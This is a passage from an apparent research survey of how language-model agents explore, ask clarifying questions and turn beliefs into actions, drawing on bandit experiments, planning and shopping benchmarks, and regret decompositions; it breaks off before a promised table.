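Short tests can hide this failure. GPT-4 played ten runs of 100 rounds with the same prompt, and in five of them it never pressed the best button in the last 50 rounds. Yet its median reward was 0.63, compared with 0.55 for UCB, on a scale where always pressing the best button would average 1. In some of the other runs, GPT-4 found the best button early and stayed with it.

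When Krishnamurthy and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a probability for each button instead of a single choice, it kept using all five about equally. Choosing equally among them loses an average of 0.16 per round, not much less than the 0.20 lost by staying on a bad button. The prompt that worked included a hint to explore, listed each button's average payout and let GPT-4 reason before answering. Over 40 runs of 200 rounds with this prompt, GPT-4 never chose the best button in the second half in 3% of runs. This rose to 12% when the prompt gave a raw list of past results instead of the averages.

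Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues studied the causes in Google's Gemma 2 models in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025). With ten buttons and 50 rounds, the 2-billion-parameter model tried only four buttons on average, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 6.5. The models mostly pressed whichever button had given the best rewards among those they had tried.

The smallest model also copied the choices in its history. Schmied and colleagues wrote histories in which one button appeared repeatedly, regardless of its reward. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the 27-billion-parameter model. The researchers suspect that the habit comes from training on text, which teaches a model to continue patterns.

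They then told the 27-billion-parameter model to calculate UCB scores before choosing. It identified the highest-scoring button in 87% of its answers. When its calculation was correct, it still chose the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time and the highest-scoring button only 21% of the time. Forcing it to try every button once brought it close to UCB's performance, so it could use the evidence but didn't collect enough on its own.

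*TextBandit* (Lim, Damerla and colleagues, 2025) reported an exception, in which the small Qwen3-4B chose the best machine 89.2% of the time and UCB did so only 47.6% of the time. But the paper also reports winnings of 11,150 tokens from 12,500 rounds. The best machine paid out 65% of the time, so playing it every round should yield only about 8,125 tokens. The result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

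The experiments suggest different checks for different errors. The costs below are for 100 rounds of the 60/50 problem.

| Error | How to detect it | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Settling too early | Count the runs in which the agent never chooses the best option in the second half | 10 if it settles on B, 0 if it settles on A |
| Exploring without settling | Check whether the share of choices going to the least-used option stays high | 5 with equal use |
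| Following frequency over payoff | Supply a history in which the most common choice paid badly | 10 if B fills the history |

An agent that repeats B may be making either the first or the last of these errors, and the error can't be identified from its choices alone. If B has the better record so far, the agent may be following payoffs. If A has the better record and the agent still picks B because B appears more often, more exploration at the start wouldn't solve the problem.

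Training can reduce these errors. When Schmied and colleagues rewarded the 2-billion model for its payouts, it tried more buttons and copied less. A bonus for pressing untried buttons raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. But rewards for finishing a task can have the opposite effect. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) let agents explore text-based worlds without a task and measured the share of important places, objects and states they found. Training Qwen3-4B to complete tasks lowered its average share from 28.5% to 18.8%.

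### When the better option keeps changing

Each button's payout rate stays the same, but suppliers change their prices and rivals change their strategies. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested models on losses that changed from round to round, mainly using GPT-4 and GPT-4o, along with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral and Llama 3. In each round, the model gave a probability for each option before it knew the losses. In the main tests, it then saw the loss for every option, including those it hadn't chosen, so it did not need to explore.

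Some losses were random, while others followed a steady trend or a wave. The models also played repeated games against each other, including the prisoner's dilemma and 100 randomly generated games with three or four players. After each round, players saw their own payoffs but not the rules that produced them.

No finite experiment can prove that average regret goes to zero. Park and colleagues therefore checked whether the average usually fell from one round to the next, and fitted a curve in which total regret over T rounds grows as T to the power β. A β below 1 means the average falls. Most results passed these tests, and GPT-4 sometimes had less regret than standard no-regret algorithms.

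An agent can pass the test and still learn slowly. In 500-round tests with one kind of random loss, GPT-4o had a β of 0.85, compared with 0.60 and 0.52 for the two standard algorithms. Doubling the number of rounds cuts the average regret by about 10% when β is 0.85 and by about 28% when it is 0.52.

GPT-4 did well when the better option alternated in a simple pattern. In one such test, its regret was negative, meaning that it did better by switching than it would have by sticking to any single option. But its regret was much larger when it saw only each option's total loss instead of the full history. Totals don't show the order of events, which is the only clue to an alternating pattern. A summary did help in the test with five buttons, where order carried no information.

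GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo failed when the researchers added noise to the alternation, and also when the environment responded to the model by assigning a loss of 10 to the option it had just favoured and 0 to the other. In the second case, an agent that always puts 80% probability on its favourite loses 8 per round on average. The two options' losses add up to 10 each round, so the better fixed option loses at most 5 per round on average. The agent's regret is therefore at least 3 per round, however many rounds it plays. Splitting the probability evenly would have avoided this.

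Park and colleagues offer a theory of why a model trained only to predict text might often have no regret. Suppose the training text reports that someone clicked on film A three times, film B eight times and film C five times, and then names the person's favourite. Clicks are an imperfect guide to taste, so a model that predicts the favourite well will give B the highest probability but leave some for A and C. If the model treats past losses the same way, it will be most likely to choose the option with the lowest total loss but will sometimes choose another. This resembles a known no-regret algorithm, which adds random noise to the totals and picks the option with the lowest result.

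The proof assumes that the training text contains the best action for the person's true preferences, that the preferences and the noise are normally distributed, and that training finds the best possible model. Park and colleagues accept that these conditions may not hold for real models, whose training data are secret. When they fitted a version of the theory to GPT-4's choices, it predicted GPT-4's behaviour well in the cases where GPT-4 had succeeded, but not in those where GPT-4 had failed.

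They also proposed training models directly to reduce regret. Their objective, regret-loss, averages regret over many sequences of losses and gives more weight to the sequences with the most regret. For example, if two sequences have regrets of 2 and 4, the plain average is 3, but weighting each by the cube of its regret gives about 3.8, which is closer to the worst case. The method doesn't need anyone to label the right action.

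Small models trained this way handled both cases where GPT-4 failed about as well as a standard algorithm, though GPT-4 still had less regret in the repeated games. For one very simple type of model, the researchers proved that the best solution to a version of this objective is a known no-regret algorithm. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) develops a stricter version, based on whether the agent would have done better by replacing every use of one option with another. It also studies a single-layer model, which is far simpler than the models that run shops.

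### What newer models still get wrong

Some 2026 models settle on an option because of its name. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave models three options worth 75, 50 and 25. The main results involved no randomness, so trying each option once was enough to find the best. The labels were then swapped so that "Highest" was worth 25 and "Lowest" was worth 75. On a scale where 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst, UCB had a regret of 0.15. With the swapped labels, Qwen3-32B scored between 0.71 and 0.90 depending on the story around the task, and OLMo 3.1 reached 1.00 when the story was set in a clothing shop.

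Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mostly matched UCB, but its regret rose to 0.56 in the clothing shop when the items that seemed to suit the customer best had the lowest rewards. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, so small differences are weak evidence. A warning that labels might be misleading usually reduced regret when the labels were misleading, but often increased it when they were accurate.

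Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, tested newer models on a task closer to real work, a simulated search for a good protein. An agent had 60 noisy measurements to use on 160,000 candidates, most of which did not work at all. Each measurement could test a new candidate or re-test an old one. At the end, the agent named one winner and was scored only on that candidate's true value. The models had no tools and no memory beyond the history in each prompt. The table gives the results on an artificial set of candidates, the best of which had a true value of 8.76.

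| | Share of measurements spent on re-tests | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 |
| Simple scripted rule | 24% | 7.87 |

The models picked similar winners for different reasons. Karim and Keon split each shortfall into an exploration loss, from never measuring the better candidates, and a selection loss, from choosing the wrong one among those measured. The three models that re-tested most chose almost perfectly among the candidates they had measured, but the best of those was 0.94 to 1.04 short of the maximum. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the scripted rule but lost 0.38 at selection, compared with 0.23 for the rule, because it often relied on a single lucky reading.

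The rule had an advantage because Karim and Keon chose its re-testing rate after seeing which rate worked best. GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better than the rule on real data for one protein, though that lead is uncertain.

The models that re-tested heavily seem to have run out of new candidates to suggest. Giving them a summary of past readings, or a note on where good candidates tend to be, changed their re-testing rate by at most five percentage points. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced re-testing in all three models and helped two of them find much better winners on real protein data. An agent that keeps using a poor supplier may have the same problem. If so, a list of other suppliers would help it more than a reminder of past results.

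A model may also intend to explore but fail to do so. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied five leading models choosing laboratory experiments. The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning, but how strongly a model intended to explore had almost no relation to how unusual its choices were. Most choices were close to experiments already in the prompt, and removing those experiments from the prompt restored exploration. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models try to explore but lack the skill to do it. Gemma's failure was different, because it calculated which button to press and then pressed another.

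Early settling is the best-documented error in these newer tests. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), language models did worse than simple search rules on every task and every budget. In one task, models often found a local peak early and spent most of their remaining tries around it. Using all options equally to the end, as GPT-4 did with its five buttons, is not a prominent problem in the newer results. Copying frequent actions has mainly been a problem for very small models, though none of these 2026 experiments repeated Schmied and colleagues' test for it.

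### From buttons to suppliers

A deployed agent may have far fewer rounds than an agent in a button-pressing test. Telling a 60% success rate from a 50% one takes nearly 400 tries of each option by the usual statistical standards. An agent that places one order a week would need about 15 years to compare two suppliers this way. If it has only 12 orders left, staying with the worse supplier means 1.2 fewer successes on average, so a careful search may not be worthwhile. Settling early may therefore be reasonable in a 12-round job, even if it would be a mistake in a 500-round test. If one supplier succeeds 90% of the time and the other 50%, a few tries of each are usually enough to find the better one, and an agent that never makes them has a real fault.

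Buttons also give their rewards immediately. Advertising, as in the 77-hour businesses, may take longer to produce results, and an agent that judges it too soon could drop a good option or keep a bad one. Sometimes the result never arrives, as with a customer who leaves without buying. None of the button experiments tested delayed or missing results.

In real work, the rounds differ too. A supplier that was late with glass may be reliable with screws, so the agent has to decide which past orders are relevant to the next one. Choi and colleagues tested something similar with groups of agents that could consult each other on questions. Telling the agents to balance exploring with using what they knew often worked worse than consulting others at random. An algorithm that used both each agent's record and how its answers differed from the others' did better.

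Tests with meaningless buttons can also make models look worse than they would be in real use. Most names in a supplier's catalogue are informative, and when the labels in Austin and colleagues' test were accurate, Qwen3-32B's regret fell as low as 0.00, compared with 0.15 for UCB. A deployed agent can often run code as well, so it could calculate UCB scores exactly. But it would first have to recognise that, for example, this week's order is another round of the same problem.

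There is some evidence that current agents improve with repetition on long tasks. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), Claude Opus 5's completion score rose from 42.2% on the first trial to 47.7% on the second, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 27.0% to 40.2%. Extra effort may explain part of the improvement, since Sonnet used more than twice as many tokens the second time. GPT-5.6 Terra improved from 27.8% to 33.2% with only 4% more tokens, which is better evidence of learning. But a higher score doesn't show that an agent stopped repeating a particular mistake, because it may have done better elsewhere.

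A more realistic test would copy the agent's job, including the usual number of orders, the usual delays and the notes it keeps between sessions. An agent with no record of last week's late delivery can't learn from it. An evaluator could secretly make one supplier worse halfway through and count how many orders the agent then places with that supplier. Repeating the test with the suppliers' names swapped would show whether the agent was responding to the deliveries or to the names.

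## How much is lost because agents do not find out enough?

Some bad choices come before an agent has any history to learn from, because it acted without finding out something it could have asked or tested. This formula gives the value of that information:

**value of information = lowest average cost without the answer − average of the lowest costs after each possible answer**

For the $100 part, an agent that knew next month's price would pay 0.8 × $80 + 0.2 × $100 = $84 on average instead of $94, so perfect knowledge of the price is worth $10. An agent that pays $12 for a forecast loses at least $2 on average, however good the forecast is.

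An imperfect forecast is worth less than a perfect one. If a forecast is right nine times in ten, whichever way the price moves, an agent that follows it pays $86.60 on average, so the forecast is worth $7.40. A forecast that is right only six times in ten is worth nothing, because the agent should wait whatever it predicts. Waiting is cheaper whenever the chance of a fall is above 71%, and that chance is still about 73% after the forecast predicts a rise.

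An agent under-asks when it skips a question whose answer is worth more than it costs, and over-asks when it pays more for an answer than it is worth. For example, an agent that waits without buying a perfect forecast for $3 has an ex ante regret of $7. An agent that pays $3 for the useless forecast has a regret of $3.

### Planning with facts missing

The planning tasks of Tang and colleagues give an unusually exact measure of under-asking, because software can calculate how much each missing fact matters. The agent gets a short request and a set of records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, has a few notes about the current day that are missing from the records. The agent can question the operator and run a solver before it submits a plan. A judging program then scores the plan using a reference model of the full problem with every note applied, which the agent never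 sees.

The 43 tasks contain 235 hidden facts. About 48% change a number, such as how many truck trips are possible today. Another 25% add a constraint, and 18% make something unavailable, such as a road that has closed. The remaining 9% change what the plan should optimise.

Tang and colleagues price each fact by minimax regret:

**price of a fact = min over plans x of max{loss of x if the fact is false, loss of x if it is true}**

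In the task where a vehicle may have to return by 10:00 instead of 11:40, a plan with a late return fails completely if the earlier deadline applies, which is a loss of 1. The safest plan brings the vehicle back by 10:00, but if the deadline is really 11:40, it covers 35.3% more distance than necessary, which is a loss of 0.353. This is the most an agent can lose if it follows the safest plan without finding out the deadline.

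The loss from not knowing a note depends on what else the agent knows. Once the agent has learned the other notes, the loss from not knowing the 10:00 deadline drops to 0.007, while the loss from not knowing the 25-minute limit on each ride rises from 0 to 0.141. So an agent can't rank its questions once at the start and then ask them in that order.

The minimax price also doesn't depend on how likely the fact is to be true. It is the most the answer could be worth at any probability. If there is a one in ten chance of the earlier deadline, planning for a late return loses only 0.1 on average, so asking is worth at most 0.1. A careless agent can still lose more than the minimax price. If it trusts the records and sends the vehicle on a long route, it loses the full 1 when the earlier deadline applies.

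Many of the important facts have a "twin", a similar fact that doesn't change the best plan, so the agent loses nothing by not knowing it. In the same task, a second vehicle has to be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but doesn't affect the best plan. An agent that understands its own plan should ask about the first vehicle but not the second.

| | Questions per task | Important facts learned | Twins learned | Loss when told everything | Loss when it had to ask |
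|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 0.17 | 0.98 |

In their first plans, made before any feedback, all four models lost more from missing information than from poor planning. When the models had to ask for information, between 58% and 98% of these plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5% to 28% when they had every fact from the start.

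Asking more questions wasn't enough to uncover most of the important facts. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions but learned only 37% of the important facts, along with 39% of the twins. It therefore under-asked and over-asked in the same conversation. Because the operator could send at most 15 messages, a question about a twin could take the place of a useful one.

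The operator answers only questions about a specific object, so an agent cannot collect every note by asking "any other constraints?". A dispatcher in a real depot might well answer that question in full. The losses may therefore be higher than they would be with someone who answers open questions.

When the models could revise a rejected plan up to twice, their average losses fell to between 0.42 and 0.62. Even GLM-5.3 Flash, which hardly asked anything, improved from 0.98 to 0.62. Revision would be of little use to a dispatcher who learned of the mistake only after the vehicles had left.

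### Shopping for someone who leaves things out

A shopper may not know what to mention. In November 2026, the payments company Visa (2026) published a test of 22 models from 12 labs on 15 shopping tasks. Each model tried each task three times, for 45 runs per model and 990 in all. According to *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026), the shopper was also an AI agent and volunteered only some of its needs. In one task, the shopper mentions a relative's favourite brand of TV but leaves out the budget and the features needed for family videos and gaming. To pass, a model had to uncover every need and then either buy a suitable product or correctly decide to buy nothing.

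The models passed 57.2% of runs. Roberts reports that a Google Gemini model and a Meta Muse model tied for the best score, passing 37 of 45 runs (82.2%). The worst model passed 28.9%. About 54% of the failed runs still ended in a purchase, so about 23% of all runs were failures in which the agent bought something.

Some of those purchases may have been fine, because a run also failed if the agent bought a suitable TV without uncovering all the shopper's needs. Visa scored runs this way to exclude lucky guesses, which is sensible for judging how an agent decides. But the shopper loses no money on a lucky guess, so the failure rate can't be converted into money lost.

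The five models that uncovered the most needs passed 70.2% of runs, and the five that uncovered the fewest passed 44.4%. This is weak evidence that asking leads to better purchases, because uncovering the needs was a condition for passing. A different shopping test, *EComAgentBench* (2026), scored the product the agent recommended. Average accuracy was 51.8% when a request had at most one implicit requirement and 27.2% when it had three or more. Agents that asked questions early did no better on hidden requirements than agents that searched for longer.

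Visa has a commercial interest in these results. It sells services for purchases by AI agents, and its announcement presents them as an answer to shoppers' lack of trust. However, it has put replays of the runs online for outsiders to examine.

### When asking is not worth it

Every question takes up someone's time, and the work may stop until the answer arrives. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for questions that agents didn't need to ask. They took complete instructions for office, programming and tool-use tasks, deleted one or two pieces of information, and ran agents several times on each altered task. If every run failed, they called the missing information "outcome-critical". If some runs succeeded but the results varied, they called it "divergent". If the agents filled the gap correctly every time, they called it "benign", because asking about it would only have taken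 up the user's time.

GPT-5.2 tended to ask too many questions and the Gemini models too few. When Claude Opus 4.5 could ask questions, its success rate on tool-use tasks with two missing pieces of information rose from 38.7% to 80.6%, counting a task as a success if at least one of three attempts worked. These models are now about a year old. Pu and colleagues also report the gain per question, but leave weighing it against the burden of interrupting someone to later work.

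Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an agent that makes this comparison. It lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. For each meaning, it simulates how the user would answer a possible question and estimates how good its next action would be after that answer. It subtracts a penalty for the question and the reply, and asks only if the result is higher than the value of acting immediately.

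In simulated household tasks, this agent satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did better than an agent that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, so giving a model more time to think may not make it ask enough.

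Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that asking a question often has no benefit if the user can easily correct the agent afterwards. Suppose an agent is 70% sure which meeting room its user wants. Asking costs $1 of the user's time, and so does correcting a wrong booking. Booking immediately costs an average of $0.30 in corrections, so the agent shouldn't ask. If a wrong booking also loses a $200 deposit, booking immediately costs about $60 on average, so the agent should ask, even though it is no less sure of the room.

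An agent that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level would treat both bookings alike. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, compared such rules with a rule that weighs the expected gain from a question against the user's effort. This rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative across four areas, including flight booking and medical diagnosis.

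### Running an experiment first

Sometimes nobody has the answer, and the agent has to run an experiment to find it. In *CrashGym*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured the value of such experiments in a simulated financial market that is about to crash. A large sale pushes the price down. The fall can force a trader with borrowed money to sell, which lowers the price further, and it can lead the main dealer to offer to buy less. Each version of the market has one of these mechanisms, both or neither.

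Before the crash, the agent either makes the indebted trader sell half its holding early or places a standing offer to buy. The early sale prevents some forced selling later, while the standing offer absorbs sales during the crash, so the better choice depends on the market.

In some conditions, the agent could run experiments in a laboratory copy of the market before choosing an intervention. One experiment compared the market with and without the early sale, another compared it with and without the standing offer, and a third compared the market with itself. Each experiment used eight runs with different random events. After the agent chose, the simulator tested both interventions in eight new runs and calculated the regret from the average utility of each feasible intervention.

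Utility is lower when the price falls further or stays low for longer, and when the intervention costs more in trading fees. An intervention counts as feasible only if all its orders go through.

GPT-5.6 Luna made 48 decisions in each condition, two for each of 24 new markets:

| What Luna could do before choosing | Average regret | Chose the better intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Read a description of the market | 8.88 | 30 of 48 |
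| Also run experiments that returned a fixed result from another market | 6.51 | 33 of 48 |
| Also run experiments in a copy of the market | 3.79 | 37 of 48 |
| Also run experiments in a copy where traders' strategies didn't adapt | 2.66 | 44 of 48 |

Access to the full copy reduced average regret by 5.09 units, or 57%. The 95% interval runs from about 1 to 9.5 units, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The units are the simulator's own score, which nobody has converted into money.

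It is also unclear how much the experimental results themselves helped. Luna's regret was lower with real experiments than with the fixed results, but chance could explain the difference. The fixed results came from an actual simulation of a crash, so Luna may have learned something about crashes in general from them. Regret was lowest with the copy whose traders did not adapt, but chance could also explain the difference between that copy and the full one. Two other models completed too few decisions for a comparison. In an earlier exploratory study, all four models tested had lower average regret with access to the laboratory.

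Luna used the full copy between four and seven times per decision. There were only three different experiments, so at least one request in every decision was a repeat, which returned the same result. The repeats cost Luna nothing because Lu and colleagues charged no fee for experiments. With a fee, the value of experimenting would be lower than 5.09 and the repeats would be clear cases of over-asking.

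The laboratory contained more useful information than Luna used. In the exploratory study, a simple rule that picked whichever intervention scored better in the full copy had an average regret of 0.59, compared with 4.55 for Luna with access to the same copy. Part of the gap may arise because the rule used the complete scores, while Luna saw only summaries.

### Working out which searches mattered

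Most agents look for facts by searching documents, and a correct final answer doesn't show which searches were useful. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied counterfactual replay to this problem. The agent could search, read a passage, check a claim against a passage, or give its answer. The method replays a chosen step once with the original action and once with a feasible alternative. A run scores 1 only if the agent gives the right answer and cites all the evidence needed for it. The difference between the two scores is one sample of the step's value.

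Replaying every step would be too expensive, so a separate model predicts each step's worth and the method replays a random selection to correct the predictions. For a replayed step,

**estimate = prediction + (measured difference − prediction) / q**

where q is the chance that the method selected the step. Suppose the prediction is 0.2, the step is really worth nothing, and q is one quarter. Three times in four, there is no replay and the estimate stays at 0.2. The other time, it becomes 0.2 − 0.2/0.25 = −0.6. The average is zero, which is correct, although every single estimate is wrong.

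Meng and colleagues used these estimates to train Qwen2.5-7B. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require linking facts from several passages, the trained model got both the answer and the evidence right 56.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a method with the same access to replays but without this correction. On the harder MuSiQue questions, leaving out the credit for searches lowered the score by 1.18 points, leaving out the credit for checking claims lowered it by 1.10, and leaving out the credit for reading passages lowered it by 0.68.

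The method is better at finding useful searches than at discouraging needless ones. A search that changes nothing gets a credit of about zero when the alternative also changes nothing, because the final score doesn't include a penalty for searching. An evaluator who wants to detect needless searches has to subtract a penalty for each search.

### Whose error is a missed question?

An agent makes an error by not asking a question if it could have asked and the question was worth more than it cost, given what the agent knew at the time. Suppose a shopper's new TV doesn't work properly with the family's games console, which the shopper never mentioned. If returning the TV costs $60 and one shopper in four has a console that the TV doesn't suit, asking about consoles is worth up to $15. The question takes up perhaps 50 cents' worth of the shopper's time, so the agent should have asked. Suppose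 instead that the TV gets stuck on an unusually narrow staircase, which happens to one buyer in a thousand. Asking about the stairs was worth at most six cents, so the omission is the shopper's, even though the loss is the same $60.

The wording of a request can also give the agent a reason to ask. "Use the latest dataset" doesn't specify which dataset the principal means, and an agent that guesses takes a risk it could have avoided. Pu and colleagues found that vague phrases such as "the file" can be harder for agents than a detail that is missing altogether, because agents often make a confident wrong assumption. But if a principal wants a list of users aged 18 to 34 and asks for "all users", the request is clear and complete. Pu and colleagues remove such cases from their test because the agent has correctly done a different task. The missing age limit is the principal's omission unless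 something else in the agent's files pointed to it.

An agent isn't at fault for not asking a question it had no way to ask, as may have been the case with the second snowboard in Project Deal. The principal bears more of the responsibility if the agent asks and gets no useful answer. In a study by Tang and colleagues, when people played the operator, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact needed to correct it. For a standard language model in the same role, the figure was only 7%. The participants were told to answer only specific questions and lost nothing if the plan failed, so a real dispatcher might be more helpful. Still, an agent that does well with a simulated shopper may do worse with a person who just replies "not that one".

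Both sides can be at fault for the same loss, as at PocketOS. If a dispatcher forgets to mention the 10:00 return and the agent doesn't ask, the agent's share of the fault depends on how likely such a change seemed beforehand. An evaluator may be able to estimate that likelihood from past records. If return times had changed on three of the last twenty days and the agent had access to that history, it had good reason to ask.

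## Why do agents choose badly when they have the facts?

An agent can have all the facts it needs and still pick the worse option. In the example of the $100 part, buying now leads to an average ex post regret of $16. Of that, $10 is due to uncertainty about next month's price, and the other $6 is due to a poor choice given the odds.

That $6 can come from wrong odds or from a bad use of the right ones. To measure each part, *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* works out which action would be best if the model's reported probability were correct. If we call this the implied action, then

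**belief loss = average cost of the implied action − average cost of the best action**

**optimisation residual = average cost of the action chosen − average cost of the implied action**

All these averages use the true probability, and the two parts add up to the ex ante regret. For the part, where the true chance of a price fall is 0.8, three agents might compare as follows:

| Reported chance of a fall | Action | Belief loss | Optimisation residual | Ex ante regret |
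|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Buys | $6 | $0 | $6 |
| 0.8 | Buys | $0 | $6 | $6 |
| 0.6 | Waits | $6 | −$6 | $0 |

The agent in the last row made the right choice, although its estimate implied the wrong one. It may have based its choice on a different probability from the one it reported.

### Wrong odds or a wrong choice?

The September 2026 study applied these formulas to 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Each prompt listed past cases with up to five yes-or-no features and their outcomes. The model estimated the probability of a positive outcome for a new case. In separate sessions, it decided whether to label the case positive, under nine ratios between the costs of a false alarm and a miss.

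Several models made no errors with zero or one feature when they reasoned first. The table shows some of the results with five features, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible regret. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Model | Reasoning | Total regret | Belief loss | Optimisation residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| GPT-5.5 | Medium | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
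| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Minimal | 0.045 | 0.011 | 0.034 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | High | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | High | 0.016 | 0.026 | −0.010 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | None | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.061 |

With little or no reasoning, GPT-5.5, Flash Lite and Qwen lost more from poor choices than from wrong probability estimates. Reasoning removed most of the loss from poor choices for GPT-5.5 and Flash Lite, so most of their remaining loss came from wrong estimates. Sonnet lost more from wrong estimates even without reasoning. On average, Gemini 3.5 Flash made better decisions than its estimates implied, like the agent that reports 0.6 but waits.

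To find out what caused the residual, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 its own probabilities and asked only for the decision. Without reasoning, it chose the implied action 87.7% of the time, barely more than the 87.0% when it had to work from the data, so it probably had trouble applying the costs. With medium reasoning, it chose the implied action every time, so its small residual at that setting in the main test probably came from using different odds when it decided, not from an inability to weigh costs.

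Belief loss also depends on what the evaluator assumes about the data. In this benchmark, the true probability depended on how many features a case had, regardless of which ones, but the prompts didn't mention this. A model could reasonably have looked only at past cases with exactly the same features. With those exact matches as the standard, GPT-5.5's regret with medium reasoning fell from 0.021 to about zero, while regret rose for some weaker models. An evaluator could therefore conclude that GPT-5.5 had the odds wrong when it had only made a different, defensible assumption.

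More accurate forecasts don't always lead to much better decisions. Training Qwen3-8B to forecast hail more accurately reduced its belief loss by 0.125. When the model then decided whether to issue a warning, its total regret fell by 0.111 if its forecast stayed in the conversation, but by only 0.024 if it decided in a separate session. Training on the decisions alone reduced total regret by 0.184 but belief loss by only 0.020, so good decisions don't prove that a model can report accurate probabilities.

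A residual can also arise because the stakes change the model's estimate. An agent might put the chance of a price fall at 0.8 when given only the market data, then at 0.6 when also told what a rise would cost. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by asking for the probability twice, once from the evidence alone and once alongside the decision. In one case, the penalty is 100 for supporting a student unnecessarily and 1,000 for failing to prevent a dropout, so support is the better choice whenever the chance of dropping out is above 9%.

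Yamin and colleagues tested six small models, with roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters, and found that they made two errors. The models changed their estimates when told the stakes, and they also acted against the estimates they gave with their decisions. The team then trained each model on its own original estimates, paired with the actions those estimates implied. This made the models much more consistent, even in subject areas left out of the training, but it can't correct wrong estimates because the training data uses the model's own.

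### Estimating beliefs and values in a grid world

In both of these studies, the prompt gave the costs and the model reported its odds. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) instead estimated the odds and the values from a model's activations and behaviour. The model was gpt-oss-20b, an open model with about 20 billion parameters. It had to cross a nine-by-nine grid, collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Over 200 runs it chose 3,194 moves, each left, right, up or down. The researchers compared the move it gave immediately with the move it gave after reasoning.

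They trained classifiers to read the model's position, and the state of the key and door, from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They then looked for values of the squares that would best explain the model's own moves. Their split is the same as $16 = $6 + $10:

**expected regret = belief–action gap + value of perfect information**

**belief–action gap = max over a′ of E[V(a′, s)] − E[V(a, s)]**

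**value of perfect information = E[max over a′ of V(a′, s)] − max over a′ of E[V(a′, s)]**

Here a is the move the model made, V is the inferred value of where a move leads, and E is an average over the states s the model might be in, weighted by the classifiers' probabilities. The gap is calculated from the model's beliefs, even when they are wrong. If an agent buys because it wrongly puts the chance of a price fall at 0.6, its belief loss is $6 but its belief–action gap is zero.

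| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty about the state (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Reasoning cut the gap by 43%, but the estimated uncertainty grew. The gap also fell when Okcu and colleagues looked only at decisions where every classifier was right, and only at states the classifiers had not seen in training. This evidence suggests that the model's moves became more consistent with its beliefs, although those beliefs did not become more certain.

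The sizes of these numbers are much less certain. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, while random guessing among the four moves would get 25%. If those values describe the model's aims poorly, a sensible move can look inconsistent. Part of the drop in the gap may reflect the better fit after reasoning.

It is also unclear whether the model became less certain of where it was. Classifiers reading its activations identified its exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. But the prompt showed the whole grid, including the model's position, at every step, so the model may have had less need to carry its position in those activations by the end of its reasoning. In that case, the extra uncertainty would be in the classifiers' predictions rather than in the model.

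### Right about the facts, wrong about the action

A simpler method is to ask a model about the facts and compare its answers with its actions. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, did this in October 2026 for 19,663 moments in agents' runs from household simulations, text games, customer service and other tasks. At each moment, the model chose the next action from a list. It also answered factual questions, such as whether the last action had succeeded, what the agent was holding or whether a rule allowed an action. The model answered each question separately so that no answer could influence another.

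Seventeen of the 18 systems choose in one pass, without writing out any reasoning. Most of these are "System One" models, which developers sell or release as a fast, cheap way to make an agent's routine decisions. The exception was GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasoned first. For the six most accurate systems, 73 to 85% of wrong actions came at moments where the system had answered every factual question correctly. Four of the six are in this table:

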